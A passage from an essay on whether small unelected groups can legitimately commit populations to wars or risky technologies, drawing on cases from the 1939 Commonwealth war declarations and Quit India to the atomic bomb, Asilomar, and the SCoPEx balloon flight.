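Reiter and Stam responded to Downes later that year in *Correspondence* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009). The statistical case that democracies choose their wars better seems fairly weak because it leaves out draws, which makes democratic leaders' judgment look better than it was. Leaders who choose wars carefully should avoid damaging stalemates as well as defeats. Supporters of Reiter and Stam's view can fairly say that a draw isn't a defeat, and that one badly chosen war doesn't refute a general tendency.

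Even a strong result would need careful interpretation. According to Downes, the argument implies that democracies "pick on weak or vulnerable opponents". A government that did so would win most of its wars and might satisfy its voters, but its decisions could still be very bad for everyone affected, including the people it attacked.

### Dictators who have someone to answer to

Studies of who starts conflicts avoid some of these problems, because they include the years in which a government could have used force and didn't. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) used data from 1946 to 1999 to compare dictatorships by whether other insiders could hold the leader accountable and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, senior party officials could remove the leader, as they did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but nobody in Saddam Hussein's Iraq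 could remove him.

Civilian dictatorships with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks argues that regimes run by one man are more dangerous because nobody can reliably restrain or remove him, and because the men who come to lead them tend to be unusually willing to use force. Officers in military juntas can hold the leader to account, but they are less sceptical of using force than civilians. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) describes earlier research that similarly found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and personal dictatorships more prone to conflict.

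These results are better evidence against unaccountable leaders than against small or unelected groups. A committee of party officials is small and unelected by the population, but its power to dismiss the leader seems to make the regime less likely to start conflicts. The comparison can't show that accountability alone caused the difference, since the two kinds of regime also attract different leaders and may face different enemies. Starting fewer conflicts also isn't always the better decision, because a government that never used force might fail to stop a massacre in a neighboring country.

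If the same pattern held for companies, a chief executive whom an independent board could dismiss would be less worrying than a founder who controlled most of the votes. The board's motives would also matter. Directors whose wealth depended on the next release could dismiss the chief executive too, but, like the officers in a junta, they might be more likely to do so for being too cautious than for being reckless.

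### From wars to technologies

There is good reason to doubt that the pattern would carry over. Kant expected citizens to be careful because they suffer in most wars that their government loses. Directors who answer only to customers and shareholders have less reason to be careful about the risks to everyone else. Kant's argument would apply only if the people who could say no included the people in danger.

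A leader who starts a war and loses it may lose office, and other leaders can learn from this. The makers of a powerful technology may get no such warning, because a release with a small yearly risk of disaster can look like a success for years.

Researchers also have a rough measure of success in war, since they can usually agree on who won, but they have no comparable measure for technologies. Counting deaths would leave out the people a withheld product could have saved, and would miss reckless releases that turned out well. A fair comparison between companies and public bodies would have to judge each decision by what the deciders could have known at the time, and include the technologies they decided not to release. Including those is especially difficult because a company may never disclose a product it abandoned.

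Suppose researchers found that accountable bodies decide better on average. On Raz's account, this would be a reason to prefer them, but not a conclusive one, because his test applies to each person separately. The finding would matter much less to theorists who base legitimacy on people having an equal say.

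## Unelected rulers who took populations into war

Individual cases are better evidence than regime statistics of what happens when a population learns that someone it never chose has committed it to a war. September 1939 is an especially useful case because one king's governments used different procedures to follow him into the war or stay out of it.

Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, two days after German troops invaded Poland. George VI was also king of Australia, Canada and South Africa, and emperor of India, and Ireland still belonged to the Commonwealth.

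### One king and five procedures

| Country | How it decided in September 1939 | Who could remove the deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The prime minister announced war on the 3rd, and Parliament met on the 6th | Australian voters |
| Canada | Parliament approved on the 9th, and the King declared war for Canada on the 10th | Canadian voters |
| South Africa | The House of Assembly chose war on the 4th, by 80 votes to 67 | An almost entirely white electorate |
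| Ireland | The government stayed neutral, under a constitution that forbade war without the lower house's assent | Irish voters |
| India | The viceroy announced war on the 3rd | The British government |

Australian Prime Minister Robert Menzies thought he had nothing to decide. He told the country by radio that Britain had declared war and that, as a result, Australia was at war too. Canadian Prime Minister Mackenzie King had long promised that Parliament would decide. His government invoked emergency powers before Parliament met, so members didn't have an entirely free choice. But they debated the war for three days and approved it without a recorded vote.

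South Africa's cabinet split between the prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, who wanted neutrality, and his deputy, Jan Smuts, who wanted to break with Germany. Hertzog lost the vote in parliament, but would have won if seven members had changed sides. The governor-general refused his request for an election, and Smuts formed a government that went to war. Black Africans, about two-thirds of the population, had almost no say in the decision.

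On the same evening, the prime minister of Australia, Robert Menzies, and the viceroy of India each announced on the radio that their country was at war because Britain was. There was an outcry in India and very little in Australia. One difference is that Menzies belonged to a party that Australians had elected and could dismiss. They nearly did so in 1940, and he lost office the following year. This suggests that being able to remove the person who decides can matter more than voting on the decision beforehand. But most Australians had British ancestors and supported the war anyway, so the comparison can't separate the effect of elections from that of sympathy with Britain.

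### What the law gave the viceroy

The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, spoke from Simla at 8.30 in the evening. The King had already declared war on the advice of the British cabinet, and in law the King's war included India, though historians often write that Linlithgow declared it. Linlithgow's own choice was whether to consult anyone in India, and Raghavan (2016) notes in *India's War* that the viceroy had not consulted his Executive Council, the Central Legislative Assembly or any Indian leader.

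He was legally entitled to do that. The British Parliament's *Government of India Act 1935* provided for a federation of provinces and princely states, with a central council of ministers. Section 11 gave control of defence and most external affairs to the Governor-General (the viceroy's legal title), acting "in his discretion", rather than to the ministers. This section was not in force in 1939, although people sometimes cite it as the source of his power that year. The federation could begin only when princes ruling at least half the population of the princely states had joined, and that never happened.

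Until then, the Governor-General governed with an Executive Council under older rules, which the *Government of India Act 1935* kept in force through a schedule. The King appointed the council's members. The Governor-General could overrule their majority whenever he judged that the safety, tranquillity or interests of British India were essentially at stake, and any two dissenters could then have their objection reported to London. The Assembly had an elected majority, but it could not vote on defence spending. If it refused to pass a bill that the Governor-General considered essential, he could certify the bill and make it law anyway, subject to the King's approval. In an emergency he could also issue ordinances lasting up to six months.

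The Secretary of State for India, a British cabinet minister, could give Linlithgow orders, and the House of Commons could bring down the cabinet. Linlithgow was therefore accountable, but only to a government and parliament that Indians had no part in choosing.

The Indian National Congress, the largest party, seems to have understood the law. Its leaders claimed a moral right to decide whether India went to war. Khera writes in *Indian Public Opinion on the Second World War* that they were not so naive as to claim a constitutional one. Their resolution of mid-September held that war and peace were for the Indian people to decide and that no outside authority could impose the decision on them.

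### From the September resolution to Quit India

On 11 September Linlithgow addressed the central legislature (Council of State, 1940). He read out a message from the King about India's "wide-spread attachment" to the cause, and he praised the unanimity of the princes, the party leaders and "the ordinary man and woman". He also suspended preparations for the federation.

The leaders of Congress were meeting that same week and were divided. Mohandas Gandhi alone wanted to support Britain unconditionally, though without violence. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of the party, wanted a mass campaign against British rule. The resolution (dated 14 September in most accounts, but 15 September in Khera) took a position between the two. It condemned the German attack on Poland and asked Britain to state its war aims, including whether they meant freedom for India.

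Linlithgow replied on 17 October that the goal was still dominion status, which would have put India on a level with Canada, and that Britain would consider changes to the 1935 Act after the war. In the meantime he offered a consultative group that he would chair. Congress rejected this on 22 October and told its provincial ministers to resign. They had governed seven of the eleven British provinces since the 1937 elections, and all of them had resigned by 15 November.

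*The 1940s* (Metcalf and Metcalf, 2012) describes the resignations as a protest against the viceroy's unilateral act. Khera's chronology complicates this, because the ministers stayed in office for seven weeks after the broadcast and left when Linlithgow refused to promise independence. Khera thinks a definite promise would have let Nehru persuade Gandhi and the party to fully support the war. If so, Congress was willing to overlook how India had entered the war in return for the power to make such decisions in future.

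The resignations left Indians with less power than before. British governors took over, and as *"A Glorified Maginot Line"?* points out, the British administration regained total control of most provinces. In the First World War, the government had waited until 1915 to curtail civil liberties drastically. This time, Linlithgow had issued an emergency ordinance on the first day of the war, and later that month the legislature replaced it with the Defence of India Act, which allowed censorship and detention without trial. Congress had told its members to boycott that legislative session.

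In the "August Offer" of 8 August 1940, Linlithgow proposed to add Indians to his Executive Council, set up a war advisory council, and let Indians take the main part in drawing up a constitution after the war. But if large and powerful sections of Indian society rejected a government's authority, Britain would not hand power to it. Congress thought this gave its opponents a veto and turned down the offer. That autumn Gandhi began sending out volunteers one at a time to speak against the war, and more than 20,000 people eventually went to prison.

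By the spring of 1942 Japan had taken Singapore and Rangoon. Sir Stafford Cripps, a British minister, came to Delhi with a firmer promise of dominion status after the war, but Britain would keep control of India's defence until then. Congress and the Muslim League rejected his proposals. On 8 August Congress called on the British to quit India and announced a mass non-violent struggle. The police arrested its leaders before dawn the next day, and without them the protests became violent in many places. Crowds cut communications with Bengal and Assam and endangered supplies to the troops facing Japan.

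The government broke the movement within about two months. It reported that police and soldiers had shot dead 1,028 people and wounded 3,200, and that about 60 policemen had died. In *The Discovery of India* (1946), Nehru called the official figures for deaths by shooting a gross underestimate. Popular estimates ran to 25,000 deaths. He thought this was probably too high and suggested that 10,000 might be closer.

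### Who could have answered for India

A defender of Linlithgow could say that no Indian body could have answered him for the whole country. The Muslim League, led by Muhammad Ali Jinnah, denied that Congress spoke for Muslims, and it celebrated the resignation of the Congress ministries with a "Day of Deliverance" on 22 December 1939. The ministries of Punjab and Bengal, backed by their legislatures, promised Britain full support. The princes offered men and money, although an organisation of their subjects denied that the princes spoke for them. The Hindu Mahasabha, a Hindu nationalist party, urged Hindus to enlist.

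These disagreements undermine any claim that Congress alone could have consented or refused on India's behalf, but they are a poor reason for asking nobody. South Africans were deeply divided too, and their parliament settled the matter in a day. India also had a central assembly. Only about 1.4 million people could vote for it, so its approval would have been a weak mandate, but still a stronger one than having no vote at all.

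The support from Punjab and Bengal is harder to dismiss. Punjab had long provided more of the army's recruits than any other province, and its elected government wanted to fight. But no province could have chosen neutrality, so their support affected only how willingly they took part in the war.

### Did volunteers consent to the war?

The Indian army raised some 2.5 million men, and contemporaries already recognised it as the largest volunteer army in history. The war killed or maimed nearly 90,000 of them, according to Raghavan. The enlistments could be seen as a kind of referendum, since nobody forced these men to join and far more people enlisted than ever attended a Congress meeting.

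But people had many reasons to join. Khera says that recruitment gave jobs to educated and semi-educated young men of all classes. The Hindu Mahasabha, which had no affection for the British, wanted Hindus to get military training so that they could defend India once it was free. A man who enlists for the pay really does agree to serve and obey his officers, and that agreement may bind him. But he need not agree that the viceroy had the right to take his country to war, just as someone who takes a factory job need not agree that the owners acquired their land honestly.

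Even a volunteer who endorsed the viceroy's decision could speak only for himself, and the army amounted to roughly 0.6 per cent of India's population of about 389 million. Enlistment is also poor evidence that a country consents to war, because neutral Ireland had a higher rate of enlistment than India. Lower estimates put the number of Irish citizens who joined the British forces at about 40,000, which is still more than 1 per cent of Ireland's population.

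Some soldiers later changed sides. *The "Right to Wage War" against Empire* (Mukherjee, 2019) recounts how the Indian National Army drew its core from the 55,000 Indian soldiers whom Japan captured at Singapore in February 1942. Led by Bose, it fought alongside the Japanese against the British. When Britain tried three Indian National Army officers for treason in 1945, their lawyer, Bhulabhai Desai, argued that a colonised people had a right to wage war for its freedom. The court convicted them, but the British Indian Army's commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, released them because he feared a mutiny.

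This doesn't show that Indians opposed the war either, since prisoners of war have strong reasons to please their captors. It is more revealing that Auchinleck wrote privately in November 1945 that most of the Indian officers who had stayed loyal were nationalists. They had fought a long war for the King while believing he had no right to rule their country.

### Whether a just cause is enough

Hardly anyone in Indian politics defended Nazi Germany, and Khera says that all parties condemned the Fascist powers. On his way home at the outbreak of war, Nehru told reporters in Rangoon that this was no time to bargain. If the war was just and Indians had a duty to join it, perhaps Linlithgow only committed them to doing that duty.

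Estlund's idea of normative consent, under which a wrongful refusal to consent has no effect, would support a version of this argument. The argument has some merit, because a ruler who takes people into a just war wrongs them less than one who takes them into a war of conquest, and Indians had their own reasons to want Germany and Japan to lose.

A just cause doesn't establish who has the right to act on it. If it did, the president of France could have declared India at war that Sunday with as much right as the viceroy. A duty to oppose Hitler also leaves nearly everything open, including how many soldiers India should send, where they should fight, how much food and money the country could spare, and who has the right to decide these things. Raghavan writes that the mobilisation imposed terrible privations on people who barely had enough to live on, and that the toll on the home front "must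 be counted in millions".

Defenders of the viceroy could reply that asking people is risky. South Africa came within seven votes of neutrality, and Ireland stayed neutral, though many people thought it should have fought. A government certain of its cause may feel that it can't risk a vote. This objection is serious, and decisive for anyone who thinks only the outcome matters. But it applies equally to voters in Britain, and it would allow any ruler who was sure of being right to stop asking them.

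Linlithgow also had months to talk to Indian politicians, since Indian troops had begun leaving for Aden, Egypt and Singapore in the spring and summer of 1939. Even after Britain declared war, he could have waited to consult them, as Canada took a week to decide before joining.

### Three other ways in

In August 1914 Britain went to war by royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining power to act without a vote in Parliament. A. J. P. Taylor's *English History 1914–1945* (1965) recounts that George V held a Privy Council at Buckingham Palace with one minister and two court officials at about 10:30 p.m. on 4 August, and they approved a proclamation of war from 11 p.m. The governors-general of the dominions and the viceroy of India then issued it on their own authority.

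The four men in the palace decided very little, though they look like an extreme case of a small unelected group. The cabinet had argued for days about whether to fight for Belgium, and ministers resigned over it. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had set out the government's position to the House of Commons on 3 August, and the Commons could have brought the government down. Counting the people who made a decision means finding those who could have changed it, and they may not be the ones who signed.

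Italy's entry into the same war in 1915 was much more the decision of a few people. Article 5 of the Statuto, Italy's 1848 constitution, let the king declare war and make treaties, and delay telling parliament until the interest and security of the state allowed it. On 26 April the government signed the secret Treaty of London with Britain, France and Russia, promising to enter the war within a month in exchange for territory, mostly from Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Antonio Salandra, and the foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, had kept the negotiations from parliament and most of their colleagues.

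Most deputies wanted to stay neutral. About 300 of them left their visiting cards at the home of Giovanni Giolitti, a former prime minister who opposed the war, and Salandra resigned. But Giolitti declined to form a government, crowds in Rome and other cities demanded war, and the king reappointed Salandra. On 20 May the Chamber of Deputies gave the government full powers by 407 votes to 74. More than half a million Italian soldiers died in the war.

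Even the legal case was incomplete. Under Article 5, treaties that burdened the state's finances or altered its territory took effect only with parliament's assent, and the Treaty of London arguably did both. The deputies voted without seeing the treaty's text, which the new Bolshevik government in Russia published in 1917.

Japan's leaders, by contrast, deliberated at length in 1941. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of their meetings in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The main ministers and the chiefs of the army and navy met in "liaison conferences" to agree on a policy, and then presented it at an imperial conference, where the president of the Privy Council asked questions on Emperor Hirohito's behalf. The liaison conference of 1 November lasted more than sixteen hours. The participants compared three courses: avoiding war, starting it at once, and preparing for it while they kept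 negotiating. The navy's chief of staff admitted that he couldn't predict how the war would go after the first two years.

They chose to prepare for war while negotiating, with a deadline at the end of the month, and an imperial conference gave the final approval for war on 1 December. The parliament had met in November and voted money for the armed forces, but nobody asked it whether to attack the United States. The constitution gave the emperor the power to declare war. By custom he approved what his advisers had agreed, and historians still dispute how free he was to refuse. The men in these meetings had doubts and voiced some of them, but nobody inside or outside the meetings could refuse on behalf of the Japanese people, about three million of whom died in the war.

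### Approval after the fact

If a population or its representatives approve a war after it has begun, their approval may seem to make up for the ruler's failure to ask them first. Similarly, under the law of agency, if an agent buys a horse without permission, the person he works for can adopt the purchase afterwards, provided she knows what he agreed to and is free to refuse.

The House of Commons came close to meeting these conditions in 1914. On 6 August it voted £100 million for the war without a division. Members had heard Grey's case, and the main British force had not yet crossed to France, so they could still have kept it at home. The vote therefore did a good deal to legitimise the war, at least for the men who could vote, though it did nothing to legitimise it for Indians.

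Italy's deputies had much less information, and refusing would have had worse consequences for them. The government had already left its old alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary and promised the Entente by treaty that Italy would fight. If parliament had refused, Italy would have had enemies in both camps and perhaps no king, since many expected Victor Emmanuel to abdicate. When a government makes refusal ruinous before a vote, winning that vote is weak evidence of what the voters would have chosen beforehand. Individual deputies could still vote no, as 74 did, but they could not undo the treaty.

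The closest India's central institutions came to ratifying its entry into the war was a motion on German aggression against Poland, which the Council of State adopted in September 1939. This chamber had at most 60 members, up to 20 of whom could be officials, and it could not take India out of the war. In 1941 the British government authorised Linlithgow to enlarge his Executive Council, and Indians outnumbered Britons on it for the first time, though they were not elected to it.

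Governments can also ratify their own acts, but this adds very little legitimacy. In April 1943 India's Federal Court held that the rule under which the government was detaining people without trial went beyond what the Defence of India Act allowed. Within days Linlithgow issued an ordinance that changed the Act and validated the earlier detentions. The highest imperial court later decided that the rule had been valid all along. Whether the detentions rested on the rule or the ordinance, Linlithgow had both held the prisoners and supplied the legal authority for holding them.

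Approval also has to come from the right people. Mackenzie King had promised Canadians, and French-speaking Quebec above all, that he would not conscript men to fight overseas. In 1942 he asked voters across the country to release him from that promise. Nearly two-thirds agreed, but over 70 per cent of those in Quebec refused. A majority can often settle a policy for everyone, but it is much less clear that it can release a government from a promise made mainly to the minority.

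Even at its best, approval given after a war has begun mainly gives a government the right to continue it. It is also some evidence that people would have agreed if asked beforehand, but it comes too late to give a say to the soldiers who have already died. In an emergency there may be nothing better, which is why Locke let the executive act first and answer for it when the legislature met. The less urgent the situation, the less reason there is to settle for approval afterwards.

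### How much a few chosen wars can prove

These wars are a poor sample because they are famous partly for being destructive or bitterly resented. Historians rarely write about wars that a small council decided against. António Salazar ruled Portugal without free elections and kept it out of the Second World War, and a list that began with him would make unelected rulers look cautious. Hand-picked cases can't show how often small groups choose badly, or that asking more people would have led to better choices.

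These cases can refute sweeping claims, since one good counterexample is enough. India shows that people do not always accept a decision as rightful just because it is lawful. Canada shows that a country can have time to consult its parliament at the start of a world war. Japan shows that haste is not always the main danger when small groups decide.

We can't know whether Linlithgow caused the Quit India movement by failing to consult anyone. Khera believes that Congress would have responded with sympathy if the viceroy had only warned it and said that he hoped for its help. But Congress had denounced the sending of troops abroad before the war began, and it wanted independence, so such a conversation in August 1939 might have changed nothing.

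The cases also concern rulers, so they apply to a company that releases a dangerous technology only to the extent that imposing a large risk on a population is like ruling it. How alike the two are can't be determined from the history of a war.

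## Earlier technologies released or held back by a few people

A ruler who takes a country into war needs its people to fight, work and pay taxes, but someone who tests a new technology usually needs nothing from the people it endangers, who may not even know it exists. Since 1942, small groups have made decisions of this kind about the atomic bomb, genetic engineering, a method of dimming sunlight and a satellite network over a battlefield.

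| Decision | Who made it, and on what authority | Whom it affected | Whom the deciders asked | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping atomic bombs, 1945 | President Truman, as commander-in-chief | People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, soldiers on both sides, and everyone who has since lived with nuclear weapons | Officials and scientists with security clearance, and the British government | Nobody |
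| Pausing and resuming research on recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Scientists without legal powers, then a US health agency and a city council | Laboratory workers, and anyone a new organism might infect | Mostly other scientists; in one city, a board of residents | The same bodies, unless an organism had already spread |
| Flying a solar geoengineering balloon, 2021 | Harvard and a Swedish state company, as owners of the equipment and launch site | Local people, and everyone if the research led to large-scale use | A committee that Harvard had appointed | Either organisation, before the launch |
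| Cutting Starlink coverage in Ukraine, 2022 | Elon Musk, as head of the company that owned the satellites | Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, and others if the war escalated | Apparently nobody outside the company | Musk |

### A calculation about everyone on earth

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that the bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled thinking, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes this remark, along with a 1946 report in which three project scientists explained why the atmosphere would not catch fire.

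They compared the energy that nuclear reactions would add to very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could keep going only if the gains were larger. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the worst, and the losses still came out larger, though only about 1.6 times as large at the most dangerous temperatures. A fission bomb would also have had to burn more than a million kilograms of fuel to heat enough air, and the bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945 contained about six kilograms. Even so, the three scientists thought their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

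"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test. During the war, the Manhattan Project relied on earlier calculations, especially by Hans Bethe, who had quickly concluded that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere.

In a well-known 1959 account, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, and the 1946 report contains none. Buck's account also fits badly with Compton's own remark, which suggests that he would have accepted no chance at all.

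Whether or not Compton used the limit of three in a million, it shows how much depends on who sets the limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war was causing every day. Someone who counted only those deaths might well have gone ahead, but that count leaves out everyone who would never have been born. The physicists were right about nitrogen, which is a good reason to trust their calculation, but it doesn't justify a physicist in Chicago choosing the acceptable risk for people in Brazil or India, who had no part in the decision.

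### The petition Truman never saw

In May 1945, with President Truman's approval, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up an Interim Committee of senior officials. According to OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Stimson gave it the job of recommending how to use atomic weapons in the war. The Nuclear Museum quotes the committee's official function, which covered wartime controls, publicity, research and legislation but did not mention whether to bomb Japan.

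The committee's members included three leaders of wartime science, officials from the Navy and State Department, and James Byrnes, the next Secretary of State. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, four physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee, which also met executives from companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

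Compton told his Chicago staff, and some of them objected. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) recommended first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place, because a surprise attack would make it much harder to agree on international control later. The report predicted an arms race and, according to the Nuclear Museum, warned that other countries might have such bombs within ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

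The committee's four physicists replied on 16 June that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, so they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. But the Science Panel (1945) also admitted that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. According to Atomic Archive, the committee sided with the panel on 21 June and chose a war plant surrounded by other buildings as a target. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative, changed his mind six days later and asked for Japan to be warned.

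The physicist Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless the country had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had the petition classified and made sure that Truman didn't see it, according to WGBH.

Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 secret ballots from mid-July.

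| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
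| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both supporters and opponents of the bombing can cite these results. Eighty-seven per cent chose an option that allowed full use in the end, and 85 per cent chose an option other than immediate use in the most militarily effective way. Nobody had defined a "military demonstration", so a supporter of the bombing could argue that Hiroshima was one. It is harder to argue that Japan then had a real chance to surrender, since the second bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later.

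Even a clear result would have been a poor mandate. Only about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted, and all of them worked for the project that made the bomb. They saw the questions individually, on copies marked "Secret" that their section chiefs had to return. But their doubts were worth hearing because they knew far more about the bomb than almost anyone else.

### How far secrecy excuses the deciders

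A public vote on a secret project would reveal it. In 1942, asking Americans whether to risk a nuclear test would have told Germany that the United States was building a bomb and expected it to work. The physicists feared that Germany might build one first, so they had a very strong reason not to consult the public at the time.

The defence of secrecy was weaker by July 1945, because Germany had surrendered and Japan was far from having a bomb. Surprise still had some military value, since with warning Japan might have shot down the aircraft or moved prisoners of war into the target area. A failed demonstration might also have encouraged Japan to fight on. These are good reasons to hide the date and the target from the public, but they don't justify keeping the petition from Truman, who already knew about the bomb and had to make the decision.

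The people who decided to use the atomic bomb could also have consulted more widely without breaking wartime secrecy. A 1943 agreement required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the bomb, and Britain gave it in July 1945 without any leak. A few leaders in Congress had known about the project since 1944, and Truman could have put the question to a small group of members from both parties. Congress had funded the project, which cost about $2 billion, but most members didn't know what the money was for, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they wanted a president to use such a weapon.

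Wider consultation before the atomic bombings would not have given Japanese civilians a say. Countries at war do not ask the enemy's citizens for permission. Moral limits on whom an army may kill protect those citizens, and even a unanimous vote in Congress could not have waived those limits. The strongest argument for the bombing was that an invasion or a longer war would have killed more people, including many in the parts of Asia that Japan still occupied. That argument is about whether the decision was right, and its strength does not depend on how many people Truman consulted.

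### Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge

In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. They feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. They had no power to enforce the moratorium, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

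In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether paused research on recombinant DNA should resume. They agreed that most of it could if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments were to wait. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, used these recommendations in its 1976 rules for the scientists it paid.

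The scientists did well by the standards of small unelected groups. They noticed the danger before any government did, and they delayed their own work. The moratorium was temporary and put nobody in danger.

Critics objected mainly to the agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and concentrated on how to do the experiments safely, which took for granted that scientists should do them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. His objection to how it was lifted is the more serious, because resuming the research put people living near laboratories at risk. The organisers could fairly reply that a meeting of less than four days had to be narrow to achieve anything, but then someone else needed to consider what they had left out.

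The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up part of that task the next year. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments in the second-highest of four risk classes. After heated public hearings, the city council asked for a three-month halt to such work, and the city manager appointed eight residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former councillor and a businessman who sold heating oil. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent months listening to scientists on both sides, questioning them, and having them debate each other.

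In January 1977 the residents unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal rules, provided that laboratories also trained their staff, tested their bacteria for unexpected resistance to antibiotics, and accepted oversight by a city committee. They held that the search for knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council put the recommendations into law in February.

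The residents of Cambridge took seven months to reach nearly the same answer as the scientists. But the new rules came from a council that the laboratory's neighbours had elected, and the council could change them. The rules also applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones that took no federal money. The delay doesn't seem to have done much damage, because Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

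The board could decide only for Cambridge, although an escaped organism could easily have crossed the river to Boston. The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years. The board is good evidence that laypeople can understand a technical question and settle it sensibly, but poor evidence that they would notice a danger the experts had missed.

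### A balloon in Sámi country

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. On a large scale it would change the weather for everyone. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned only to release at most a couple of kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, from a balloon and measure how it behaved.

The first SCoPEx flight was due to leave from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, with the help of the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. It would have tested only the balloon and its equipment. Opponents acknowledged this in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, but they objected that the flight prepared the way for releasing particles.

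Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. The Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology. At the end of March, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called off that year's flight, as the Sámi campaigners reported in *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*.

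Harvard had planned to consult the public only once the tests began to release particles. *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the letters led the project to promise consultation before any further test. No further test took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The council was objecting to the technology rather than the flight itself. A balloon carrying instruments endangers nobody, and weather services launch balloons every day without asking anyone. But Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun?*, points out that Indigenous peoples are among the most vulnerable both to climate change and to any environmental effects of geoengineering. They therefore have good reason to want a say before a project has gathered money, staff and momentum.

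It is less clear that the Saami Council should have had a veto. A farmer in the Sahel may have even more to lose from rising temperatures, and she might want to know whether geoengineering works. Neither the Council nor Harvard represented her. If every group with a serious interest could stop any experiment, nobody would learn enough to decide well whether to use or ban the technology.

Philosophers had considered who could authorise such tests long before the Kiruna flight. In *Toward Ethical Norms and Institutions for Climate Engineering Research* (2009), David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer started from the ethics of medical experiments, in which a doctor needs the patient's consent. Since it is impossible to get consent from everyone in the world, they proposed that governments consent on their people's behalf before any research outside computer models begins. They also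 wanted researchers to share risks and benefits fairly and to make each experiment no larger or longer than its purpose required.

The comparison with medicine is good because a patient may refuse even a treatment that would help her. But it is doubtful that a government can consent for its people as a patient consents for herself. Many governments are unelected, and the Sámi are a small minority in Sweden, so Sweden could have consented without giving them a say. Requiring worldwide consent for a balloon that releases nothing also seems excessive.

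Daniel Callies set a less demanding standard in *Institutional Legitimacy and Geoengineering Governance* (2018). He drew on Allen Buchanan's idea that people call an institution legitimate to agree on which institutions deserve their support. A standard that every institution or no institution could meet would not help them do this. Callies therefore asked, among other things, whether an institution does better than the available alternatives, works openly and is accountable for what it does. Harvard's advisory committee did fairly well on openness but badly on accountability, because Harvard had chosen its members and the people of Kiruna could not replace them.

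The Saami Council had no legal power to stop the flight, but it succeeded partly because a university and a state company care about their reputations. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government learned of it only afterwards. As is usual with the unilateralist's curse, public pressure had no chance to stop this careless project, though it had stopped the careful one.

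### Satellites over a battlefield

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. People often confuse two decisions Musk reportedly made that September.

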